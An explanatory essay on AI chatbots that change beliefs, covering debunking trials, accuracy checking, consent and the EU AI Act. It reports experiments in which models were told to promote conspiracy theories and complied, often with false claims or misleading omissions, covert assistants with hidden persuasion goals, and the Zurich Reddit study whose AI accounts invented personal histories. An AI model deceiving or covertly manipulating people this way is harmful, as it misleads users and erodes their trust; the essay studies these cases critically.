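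People can worry too much about backfire. In the invented example, the chatbot removes 1,600 points of false belief and adds 100. Refusing to release it would protect twenty people from a slight increase in certainty but leave eighty with a false belief they could have begun to give up. The twenty already believed the theory, so going from 80 to 85 may change nothing they do. Swire-Thompson and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers should not withhold corrections for fear of backfire. Past caution also had a drawback, since advisers told educators and journalists to avoid repeating myths because of an effect that later studies could hardly find.

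This argument is strong when the rises are small and have little effect on behaviour, but weaker when a few points can change a decision. For example, a vaccine chatbot might make eighty firm refusers a little less certain and push twenty hesitant parents into refusing. Average belief would improve even though fewer children got vaccinated.

For that reason, a health service should give more weight to vaccinations than to points on a scale. A trial may find that three more children per hundred are vaccinated with the chatbot. The chatbot may have persuaded three families and put nobody off, or persuaded eight and put off five. The trial cannot distinguish these cases, but both are good reasons to use the chatbot if the service aims to protect as many children as possible. The service should still try to find out which families, if any, the chatbot puts off, since another approach might work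 better for them.

The operator of a chatbot for violent extremists cannot rely on a net benefit in the same way, because attacks are too rare for a trial of realistic size to show that the chatbot reduces them. If the chatbot makes even one user more dangerous, the trial's averages are unlikely to reveal it. The operator therefore needs trained staff who can recognise a conversation that is going badly and step in.

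## How accurate must the system be, and who decides which beliefs are false?

A chatbot could lower belief in a conspiracy theory, leave nobody worse off and still rely on false claims. Belief ratings cannot reveal this, because an invented fact may be as persuasive as a real one. An operator has to check that the system's claims are true and that the belief it argues against is false.

### When the AI argues for the conspiracy theory

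The clearest evidence comes from 2026 experiments in which an AI argued for or against theories that participants had rated between 25 and 75. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI promoted a theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI debunked it. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o also moved belief substantially in both directions.

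The experiments had no control arm, but regression to the mean can't explain why one randomly assigned group moved up and the other down by this much. The results show that undecided people can't reliably tell during a conversation which AI is misleading them. The study included no firm sceptics, so whether an AI could convert one remains untested here.

Users' opinions of the AI are no better as a check. According to the paper's summary, participants found the AI more informative and collaborative when it promoted conspiracy theories than when it debunked them. But one passage in the results gives the opposite ranking for the pooled data, so this finding is less certain than the one about belief. Even if participants slightly preferred the debunking AI, they liked the misleading one enough that user complaints would not have exposed it.

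In the follow-up conversation that undid the harm, a fresh copy of GPT-4o had the whole transcript and rebutted the false claims one by one. But this happened immediately, while the participants were still there. A member of the public who closes the chat window may never see a correction.

In the third experiment, the team told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model then failed to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began setting out the facts and ended up arguing the other side. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% of standard GPT-4o's without the instruction. Debunking was about as effective as before. The team did not preregister this experiment, but the instruction is easy to add and seems not to harm debunking, so every developer should include it.

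However, most of the claims the AI made in favour of conspiracy theories in these three experiments were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points. As Rand put it in an article on AIhub, arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". For example, an AI can truthfully say that the CIA once drugged people in secret and that some files on a shooting are still classified, while leaving out all the evidence for a lone gunman.

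In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four leading models from early 2026. The models had their normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. The table shows what happened when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Change in belief (points) | Claims rated false |
|---|---|---|---|
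| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most conversations and declined in another 16%. Its developer had evidently found a way to make a powerful model resist such instructions, and the other three companies had not. Claude made far fewer false claims than Grok or Gemini but was at least as persuasive. This is further evidence that an AI can mislead people without making many false claims.

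This experiment also asked people to write a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. Debunking cut the share who would post in favour of the theory by 24 percentage points, whereas the misleading conversations raised it by 9 points at most. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Even so, influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X shared screenshots of answers from Uncensored AI, a public chatbot that blamed Charlie Kirk's murder on Israeli intelligence without evidence (Euronews, 2026).

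### Why more persuasive settings were often less accurate

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

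The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). People who had opposed the candidate moved more. Likely Trump voters, for example, moved 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). A similar experiment in Massachusetts on a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs had effects of more than 10 points, perhaps because fewer voters had firm views about it.

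Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of the chatbots' claims were accurate. But in experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones. Telling a model to be truthful helps, but operators still need to check whether it followed the instruction.

The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, was much larger. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models for an average of about nine minutes. Each model argued for a set position, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points.

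The researchers also varied how they trained and instructed the models. In one technique, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The table compares this technique with other changes.

| Change to the system | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
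|---|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open-source models with replies picked for persuasiveness | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open-source models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | +4.9 |
| One model told to use made-up information | −0.7 (could be chance) | −2.5 |

The first two rows show the trade-off that made the study well known. A similar trade-off appeared when the AI was prompted to present plenty of high-quality facts and evidence. This prompt was the most persuasive of the eight tested, but only 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under it, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the 500 conversations that the researchers' analysis predicted would be most persuasive, the AI made an average of about 22 checkable claims, 30% of them inaccurate. Across the whole study, it averaged about six claims per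 conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. That is six or seven inaccurate claims in each of the 500 conversations, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

The last two rows suggest that falsehoods were a by-product of the persuasion, not its cause. Telling a model to make things up did not help it persuade, and training on good examples improved accuracy with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. It seems that models persuade by making many claims, and that some get more of them wrong as they make more.

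A developer who wants accurate debunking therefore need not accept a less persuasive chatbot. But a developer who keeps adjusting the system to get the largest fall in belief, and never checks its claims, could easily make it less truthful by accident. Developers should report each new version's accuracy as well as its effect size.

### How researchers check the claims

Professional fact-checkers can read a sample of conversations, or another AI can check every claim. The 2024 DebunkBot study took the first approach. A professional checked 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

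This is an excellent result from a small sample. With no false claims in 128, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. That sounds negligible, but *Just the Facts* counted an average of 26 factual claims in a standard debunking dialogue. If a share *e* of claims is false and a conversation contains *n* of them, the chance that it includes at least one false claim is:

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

At an error rate of 2.3%, about 45% of conversations would contain at least one false claim if errors are independent. If errors cluster in a few difficult subjects, fewer conversations would contain one, but those would contain several.

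The *Science* study used GPT-4o to split the conversations into 466,769 claims, then used a version of it with web search to score each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers separately rated 198 messages, and their scores correlated strongly with the AI's (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

That correlation is reassuring, but it would have been the same if the AI had scored every message 15 points too high, so it can't show whether the AI was too lenient. The researchers also chose messages to cover the whole range from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes agreement look better than it would among similar messages. All 198 came from one version of GPT-4o, so they are weaker evidence of how well the AI judged the other models. A checker from the same family as the chatbot may also share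 its mistakes.

An imperfect checker also distorts the measured error rate in a predictable way. If 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 claims are false, a checker that catches 80% of false claims but wrongly flags 5% of true ones will flag 40 false claims and about 48 true ones. The chatbot's error rate will then appear to be 8.8% instead of 5%. If 300 of the claims were false, the same checker would flag 275, and the error rate would appear to be 27.5% instead of 30%. AI checking can therefore make accurate and inaccurate chatbots look more alike than they are.

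Operators can correct for this by combining the two methods. Professionals check a random sample of the claims that the AI flagged and another of those it passed, without knowing which is which. This shows how often the checker is wrong, and the operator can then estimate the true error rate:

error rate = (*F* − *A*) ÷ (*S* − *A*)

*F* is the share of all claims that the AI flagged, *A* is the share of true claims it flags, and *S* is the share of false claims it flags. For the first chatbot, this gives (0.0875 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 5%.

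Error rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use different cutoffs for counting a claim as false. The conspiracy experiments, for example, used a score below 40, not 50. Neither study's method would catch an argument that misleads by omission, since every claim in it might pass the accuracy check. Professionals should therefore also read some whole conversations and judge whether the AI left out anything that would have changed a reasonable person's mind.

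### How many errors are acceptable

There is no accepted limit on how many errors such a system may make. A chatbot can sensibly be compared with the material it would replace. A health service can check every sentence in a leaflet before printing it, but it can't do this for a chatbot, which writes new sentences for each user. The service may reasonably accept a few small errors in return for answers to parents' own questions, but it should decide how many before it sees the results.

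The error limit should apply to conversations, because that is what a user experiences, and it should depend on how much harm an error could do. Getting the year of a government report wrong does little damage, but telling a parent that a vaccine is safe for a child with a dangerous allergy to it could be fatal. A single answer like that in testing should delay release.

Shorter replies may make false claims less common. The brief version in *Just the Facts* cut the number of claims from 26 to 18. At an error rate of 2%, that would reduce the share of conversations with a false claim from about 41% to 30%.

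### Breaking news

Accuracy is hardest to judge in the days after a major event. On 1 December 2026, Uko reported in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that AI chatbots can counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. The story is based on *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, which covers the experiments after the Trump and Kirk shootings.

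Both experiments lowered belief, but they ran when much was still unknown. An earlier version of the study, which covered only the Trump shooting, suggests how the chatbot handled this uncertainty. Some Democrats thought the attempt was fake, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. An analysis of the conversations found that the AI had promoted critical thinking and caution as well as offering factual rebuttals. That approach is defensible when facts are still missing, because a chatbot does not need to know who was responsible to show someone that a blurry photograph proves nothing.

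In the Kirk case, some claims about the shooting were settled before others. Soon after it, thousands of posts named a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto as the killer, according to eNCA's *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*. A chatbot could have corrected that as soon as reporters had identified the banker. But the gunman was still at large then and nobody knew the motive, so a chatbot that confidently described either would have been guessing.

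Some questions stay open for longer. Deseret News' *Conspiracy theories swirl around Charlie Kirk's murder* (2026) reports that the man accused of killing Kirk pleaded not guilty in September 2026, after a judge ruled that there was enough evidence for a trial. A careful chatbot can say that prosecutors have charged him and that no evidence supports the theories about Israel, but it should not say that he did it as if a court had already decided.

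General chatbots have made mistakes in these circumstances. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination* (The Star, 2025) reports that Perplexity's account on X made a false statement about the case the day after the shooting. A Perplexity model also checked facts in the experiments on AI that promotes conspiracies. The error about the shooting does not invalidate that model's verdicts on the moon landings, but any checker that searches the web can pick up mistakes in early online reports. How a product uses search also matters. In Huo's test of foreign propaganda, the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

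An operator that wants its chatbot to respond to breaking news should give it a dated list of confirmed facts that human editors keep up to date, and have it tell users what nobody yet knows. The operator should also recheck a sample of conversations three or six months later. It can then use the claims that were reasonable at the time but turned out to be false to judge how much confidence the chatbot should express after the next event.

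### Who chooses the target

DebunkBot's users name the theory, but its makers decided in advance that it would argue against any theory named, unless the claim is "provably true", as Bittel puts it. Many claims are neither provably true nor clearly false, and under this rule DebunkBot argues against all of them.

A belief can be treated as false before the question is settled, as happened with the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. This idea was common enough in the experiments on promoting and debunking conspiracies to form one of 18 topic groups. Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made in February 2021 and stopped that May. In January 2025, the CIA said with low confidence that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one. A chatbot that persuaded thousands of people during those years that a laboratory origin was impossible would have been counted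 as successful, even though the question was still open.

Sometimes the AI decides which beliefs are false. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the researchers told ChatGPT to persuade people of the consensus among academic economists, and left the model to work out what that consensus was. Funders have influence too. The ADL supported a trial against antisemitic theories, which are false and dangerous, but an organisation with a weaker case could commission much the same chatbot.

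Freiling, Krause and Scheufele (2023), in *Science and Ethics of "Curing" Misinformation*, warn against treating public opinion as an illness. They argue that researchers and health officials have pushed for quick, untested remedies, which could do lasting damage to trust in science. They also want people to keep control over what they do with information. Their concerns clearly apply to a belief-change system, which could spread a mistaken official view to millions of people through persuasive conversations that appear neutral.

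The usual reply is that some claims can be judged true or false beyond reasonable doubt. Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, give two examples, that the Holocaust happened and that Covid-19 vaccines have saved millions of lives. Refusing to correct people who deny these facts, because experts were wrong about something else, would leave them exposed to anyone willing to lie.

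This reply is right about those examples, but it does not help with the laboratory hypothesis. Operators need a way to tell the two kinds of claim apart, and it matters who classifies them.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The chatbot only challenges beliefs that people raise themselves | Many will name claims that are true or unsettled |
| The AI model | It can judge any claim immediately | It may repeat a common mistake, and its successor may judge differently |
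| The operator or funder | The public knows whom to blame | It may pick targets that suit its own interests |
| A government agency | It often has the best data | It may protect its own policies or hide its own misconduct |
| A scientific or professional body | Its members know the evidence | It may be slow to change, or present a policy preference as a fact |
| An independent panel | It can publish its reasons and has less to gain | It is slow, and somebody has to appoint it |

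A government agency is an especially poor judge of theories about the government. The CIA, for example, could not have been trusted to judge rumours about MK Ultra. An agency's verdict would also do little to persuade people like the DebunkBot participant, quoted by Wardle and colleagues, who was "not as quick to trust official government sources".

For a system with a narrow purpose, such as a vaccine chatbot, an independent panel seems best placed to decide which beliefs are false. The panel could include specialists and members of the public with different politics, and publish each claim the chatbot may argue against, along with the evidence and a review date. A claim should qualify only if it is specific enough to be wrong and several independent sources of evidence contradict it. A denial from the organisation under suspicion should not count as one of these sources.

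No panel could list every theory that visitors might bring to DebunkBot, so the model has to be the first to judge whether a theory is false. The operator can test how well it does so by giving it, say, 100 false theories, 100 real conspiracies described as people might have described them before the proof came out, and 100 claims that experts still dispute. If the model argues against 10 of the real conspiracies, it cannot yet be trusted to decide which theories to rebut. The panel could then review a random sample of the theories real users name. When a claim is unsettled, the chatbot should explain the evidence on each side, and the operator should not count a fall in belief as a success.

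Many political questions do not belong on any of these lists. Most of the 707 issues in the *Science* study were about what Britain should do, and evidence can inform those choices without showing that one side's answer is false. A chatbot that pushes people towards one answer to such a question is campaigning, even if its claims are accurate, and its operator should not describe it as a tool against misinformation.

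## What must people be told, and what must they agree to?

A chatbot that argues accurately against a false belief can still wrong the person it talks to, for example by posing as a human or hiding its purpose. Whether it does depends largely on what that person agreed to. People who join a trial agree to let researchers assign them to a group, question them and keep their answers, while users of a deployed belief-change system agree to let it try to change their minds.

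People can consent to research without consenting to persuasion, and vice versa. Control participants who chat about cats and dogs have agreed to research, but nobody tries to persuade them. Visitors to the public DebunkBot site can choose "Do not use my data" and still argue with the bot, and Dollman found that 34% chose that option. An operator that includes a trial in its launch needs both kinds of consent and should ask for them separately, so that nobody has to become a research subject to get help.

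### The University of Zurich experiment

Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling the forum's members, its moderators or Reddit. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder.

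*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, says the researchers randomly assigned each post to a generic reply, a personalised reply or a reply in the forum's own style. For personalised replies, a language model read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then drafted 16 replies, and another model chose the best. The account waited at least ten minutes before posting, presumably to seem human.

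According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the profiling model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The age groups the model could choose from began at 18, so it could not label anyone as a child.

Some accounts made up personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described being a victim of statutory rape at 15, another that wrote "as a Black man" while criticising Black Lives Matter, and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to the draft, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content, so someone apparently read these stories and allowed them to be posted.

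The personalised replies earned a delta 18.0% of the time, the generic ones 16.8% and those in the forum's style 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human comments. However, the team replied to 1,061 posts and dropped every post that was later deleted, leaving 478. If unpersuaded people were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's success rates are too high. The comparison with human comments is also weak because they were not a randomly assigned control group. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious" in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

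The researchers had asked for ethical review in April 2024, as part of a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the university's committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to justify the approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers did not take it. Their draft says only that the committee had approved the study. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* adds that the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, and that nobody sought approval for the switch to personalised ones.

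The researchers told the moderators about the experiment after it ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments, but said that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They also pointed out that people come to this forum to hear arguments against their views. That is a reasonable defence of showing members opposing arguments, but the members had not asked for invented life stories.

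The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to block publication. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. It later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began and that no Zurich researchers or students were working on it at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the warning.

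Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then offered a "full and deeply felt apology", decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

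Nobody has measured how much harm the experiment did. According to a call to action on the AI Incident Database, the experiment wronged the people the AI may have manipulated, the groups the AI impersonated, the forum and other researchers. The damage to the forum may last longest, because people are less likely to reconsider a view in good faith if they suspect they are talking to a bot.

### When researchers may withhold information

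People who know exactly what a study is testing may behave differently, so researchers sometimes have good reason not to tell participants everything. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors*, the bioethicist Samia Hurst says a study can go ahead without consent if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Afterwards, she says, researchers must explain what they did and let people withdraw their data. If they work within a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, which on Reddit means the moderators.

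Hurst thinks the Zurich study probably no longer counted as low-risk once its AI posed as a trauma therapist, though she admits that as a reviewer she might not have foreseen it. Other methods were available. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the same forum's discussions, without posting anything. In 2026, Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion in everyday use on people who had consented to a study and knew they might encounter persuasive information.

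The table compares what people knew in three studies.

| Study | What people knew | What researchers withheld | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | Nothing | That there was a study, that an AI wrote the comments and that their personal stories were invented | Non-binding advice, then a formal warning |
| 2024 DebunkBot study | That they were in a study and would talk to an AI | That the AI had orders to persuade them | Minimal risk, exempt |
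| Velez and colleagues | That they were in a study, using an AI, and might meet persuasive information | That some assistants had orders to argue about basic income | Exempt |

In the United States, a study is called "exempt" if its risk is so low that it does not need full ethical review. Participants in the DebunkBot studies read on a consent screen that taking part was voluntary and that researchers might share their data after removing identifying details, according to the archive by Costello and colleagues. They agreed by moving to the next page. They then read that the AI was neutral, which was misleading because its instructions were to persuade them. This deception seems minor in a short, fact-based conversation with paid adults. It would be harder to defend in a public service, where no experiment depends on it.

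### Does giving true reasons need permission?

A man can tell his neighbour that the moon landings were real, and explain why the flag seemed to wave, without first asking for her consent. On one view, a debunking dialogue with an AI is no different, because the AI offers reasons and the user can reject them. To ask for permission would be to treat true information like a drug.

This view relies on a distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. Exploiting someone's biases or fears can also be manipulative, even without lying. By this test, the debunking dialogues look mostly like rational persuasion, because belief fell only about a third as much when the model had to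 argue without facts.

The Zurich comments fail the same test, however good their arguments were. When a commenter says they work at a shelter and have seen a policy's effects, readers weigh that experience as evidence, and the evidence is false if no such person exists.

The opposing view is that an AI differs too much from a neighbour for the comparison to hold, because it can be far more skilled than the person it is talking to. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI persuaded people more effectively than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand and could win £1,000. The AI's advantage seemed to come from producing more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length.

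That finding weakens the claim that users can inspect the AI's reasons. A person can think through a neighbour's two or three points, but hardly anyone can check 26 factual claims in an eight-minute conversation. The experiments in which an AI argued for conspiracy theories also showed that the freedom to reject bad reasons does not reliably protect people from them. Developers can reduce the imbalance with shorter replies, links to sources and time to read them. Shorter replies were not detectably less effective in the DebunkBot trials, so developers have little excuse for overwhelming people.

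The systems also use different personal data. DebunkBot responds to reasons that people have just typed in for that purpose, whereas the Zurich system inferred people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts. Zurich's personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than its generic ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Operators would therefore lose little by relying only on what users choose to tell them.

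Scale is another problem, but consent does less to solve it. A single chatbot can repeat one mistake to millions of people, even if each of them agreed to the conversation, whereas neighbours argue in different directions and their mistakes partly cancel out. Outside checks on the system would help more than a longer consent form. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could look for it.

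The first view is right that offering true reasons openly to an adult who can leave requires very little permission. It is enough to tell people what the conversation is for and let them decide whether to begin. Concealment matters more than skill or scale, because people cannot correct for a bias they do not know about.

### What a valid agreement would contain

Before the conversation starts, a person should know:

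- that they are talking to an AI
- which belief it will argue against
- who runs it and who pays for it
- who can read the conversation, how long the operator keeps it and when staff might pass it on
- how to stop, and that stopping carries no penalty

The disclosure can be short. For example, a vaccine chatbot could open by saying that it is an AI and not a nurse, that it will try to persuade parents that the HPV vaccine is safe for most children, and that the regional health service runs and pays for it. It could add that the clinic cannot see the conversation, that the service deletes it after 30 days, and that parents can close the chat and still book an appointment.

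DebunkBot cannot name the belief in advance because the user chooses it, but it already shows users a one-sentence summary of their theory and asks them to rate it. The same screen could tell them that the AI will argue that the theory is false, and ask whether they want to continue. The public site comes close to this by describing itself as a "conspiracy debunking bot".

A line in the terms of service would not be enough to get users' consent to persuasion by a general assistant. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, the assistant's instructions listed arguing about basic income under the heading "Private confidential goals". If a company did this to its ordinary customers, their acceptance of a clause about "relevant suggestions" would not count as consent.

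Some systems, such as bots that reply on social media or send texts to voters, contact people who have not asked for a conversation. They cannot get agreement before the first message, so that message should disclose that the sender is an AI, who operates it and what its aim is. A public reply to a public post is close to ordinary argument if the forum allows bots, which r/changemyview did not. The bot should continue only if the person answers, and should stop permanently when asked.

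### Whether disclosure would ruin the effect

The Zurich team wrote that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Part of the reason may have been that the forum banned AI comments, so openly labelled ones would probably have been removed quickly. This shows that the community objected to the experiment, but not that people stop listening when they know they are talking to an AI.

Trials that varied whether the persuader was labelled as an AI have produced conflicting results. The label made no significant difference in Boissin and colleagues' trial, but was associated with a smaller effect in Ballot and colleagues'. In *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise, with a language model, which they believed was either an AI or another person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less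 and were persuaded more.

Tomaino's explanation is that people see an AI's position as fixed and so see little point in trying to change it. If that is right, telling people they are talking to an AI might leave them less guarded. This doesn't justify hiding the fact, but it suggests that the label alone is poor protection and that people also need to know what the AI is trying to do.

There is less evidence about disclosing the aim. The warning in Costello and colleagues' experiment did not detectably weaken the debunking dialogue, although the trial could not rule out a moderate reduction in its effect. In the *Nature* study of voters, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did. In the trial by Velez and colleagues, participants rated the openly persuasive chatbot as far more biased than an ordinary one, yet it changed their views about ten times as much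 as eight weeks of covert persuasion. The open conversation also contained much more argument, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of disclosure, but it does show that people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and still change their views.

Users of the covert assistant were slightly more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them. Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the Zurich accounts before the researchers came forward. An operator that hides its purpose therefore risks losing users' trust when they find out.

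Disclosure may still do some harm. If a warning halved the effect of a vaccine chatbot, fewer children might get vaccinated, and that would be a loss. But some of the people who stopped listening would be making a choice that secrecy had denied them. An effect that disappears entirely once people know the system's aim probably did not depend much on the reasons given. The exception is when people refuse to hear good arguments because they dislike AI, and a health service can offer them a conversation with a nurse instead.

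### People who cannot freely refuse

Agreement means little if people have something to lose by refusing. Prisoners may think that talking to a deradicalisation chatbot will improve their chances of release, even if nobody has said so. Telling users that administrators can read their conversations, as happened with Aldous, is honest but does not make it easier to say no.

Operators can make it easier to refuse. Someone with no say over release or privileges should offer the chatbot, and the people who decide on release should not learn who accepted. Those who decline should get something of similar value, such as time with a mentor. If staff must read the conversations for safety, they should explain beforehand which statements they will report, and no one should use the transcripts in a risk assessment. An operator that cannot meet these conditions should not describe the conversations as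 voluntary.

The pressure is milder when a platform, doctor or employer refers someone to a chatbot. Someone who writes about violence to a general-purpose assistant and then sees an offer of help may fear losing their account or being reported to the police. The platform should say truthfully in the offer whether either could happen. A clinic should never make a vaccine appointment depend on finishing a chat.

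Children need more protection because they are less able to judge a skilled arguer and more used to obeying adults. Tech & Learning reports that the public DebunkBot is for people aged 18 and over, which rules out most school pupils. A school that wants to use a similar system should ask both the parents and the child for consent, and offer another activity that does not single out those who refuse. Teachers could also have the class analyse a conversation about an invented person's belief, so that pupils learn how the arguments work without revealing their own views or their family's.

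### Debriefing

In a debriefing, researchers tell participants what they did and why, and correct any falsehoods. Debriefing matters most when a study has misled people. When Costello and colleagues ran experiments in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories, an immediate correction more than undid the harm. A general apology weeks later would probably not work as well.

The moderators told the forum about the Zurich experiment and listed the accounts. A proper debriefing would have gone to each person the AI had replied to, identified the comments it wrote and explained which personal stories were false. That would have been difficult by then, because more than half of the posts the AI had replied to had been deleted. Reddit also understandably removed the AI's comments, but this made it harder for people to see what might have influenced them. Researchers who plan to withhold information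 should therefore work out before they begin how they will reach every participant.

In a debunking trial, the debriefing should tell participants that the AI was instructed to persuade them, and give them the sources for its main claims. Participants should then be able to withdraw their data. Researchers who later find an important error should contact everyone who saw it, so they need to keep contact details, stored separately from the transcripts, until they have checked the claims.

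If the operator of a deployed system is open about its purpose from the start, users don't need to be debriefed about it, but the operator still has to correct the system's mistakes. Because anonymous users are hard to contact, the chatbot could give each person a link to a page of corrections, or offer to send a message if one of its claims turns out to be wrong.

### What happens to the transcripts

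People who explain why they hold a belief often reveal their politics, religion, illnesses or family quarrels. Wardle and colleagues warn that researchers studying AI persuasion are building large collections of such disclosures, and call for shared rules for handling them.

Even with names removed, a participant who mentions a rare disease, an employer and a small town could be identified from the combination. Costello and colleagues describe their corrected data as "deidentified", not anonymous, for a similar reason. The corrected archive leaves out free text, exact dates, locations and detailed combinations of demographic traits. But the 2024 version is still available in the archive's public history, and other researchers have already analysed the study's public transcripts. Participants had agreed that data without identifying details could be shared, but they could not know how easily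 someone might one day use AI to link an anecdote to its author. Researchers should therefore ask separately for permission to publish what participants write.

Other people may also see the conversation. Dollman reports that the public DebunkBot site sends visitors' theories to OpenAI's model. Operators should name any company that receives the text. Velez and colleagues built a dashboard that showed researchers the transcripts, and a system that alerted them to unsafe exchanges. These are sensible protections, but people need to know that a human may read what they write.

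Operators should collect as little data as they can and set a date for deleting it. They should not reuse transcripts for advertising, campaigning or training other persuasive systems without fresh consent. DebunkBot warns users not to give identifying details, which helps, although people can forget the warning in the middle of an argument. If a vaccine trial will check a child's record in a register, parents should consent to that check specifically, not just to "research" in general.

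European data protection law gives special protection to data about health, political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs. An operator usually needs explicit consent to process it, unless another legal exception applies. Most conversations with a belief-change system probably contain such data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else. The ban can apply even if nobody intended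 the distortion.

A separate ban covers systems that distort behaviour in harmful ways by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

An honest debunking chatbot is very unlikely to break these rules. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to judge for themselves. A chatbot that lied to a parent about a dangerous vaccine allergy might well meet the conditions for the ban. One that covertly changed someone's opinion of basic income probably would not, because it is hard to show that this led to a harmful decision. The ban therefore does not cover a good deal of hidden persuasion.

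The EU's duty to disclose AI fills part of that gap. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. The rule applies to a vaccine chatbot or a campaign bot offered in the EU, even if the provider is based elsewhere.

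However, this duty does not require the operator to say that the AI is trying to change a belief, or which belief it is. Someone could learn that they are talking to an AI and still think it is neutral, as participants in most debunking trials did. Operators who want valid consent will have to do more than this part of the law requires.

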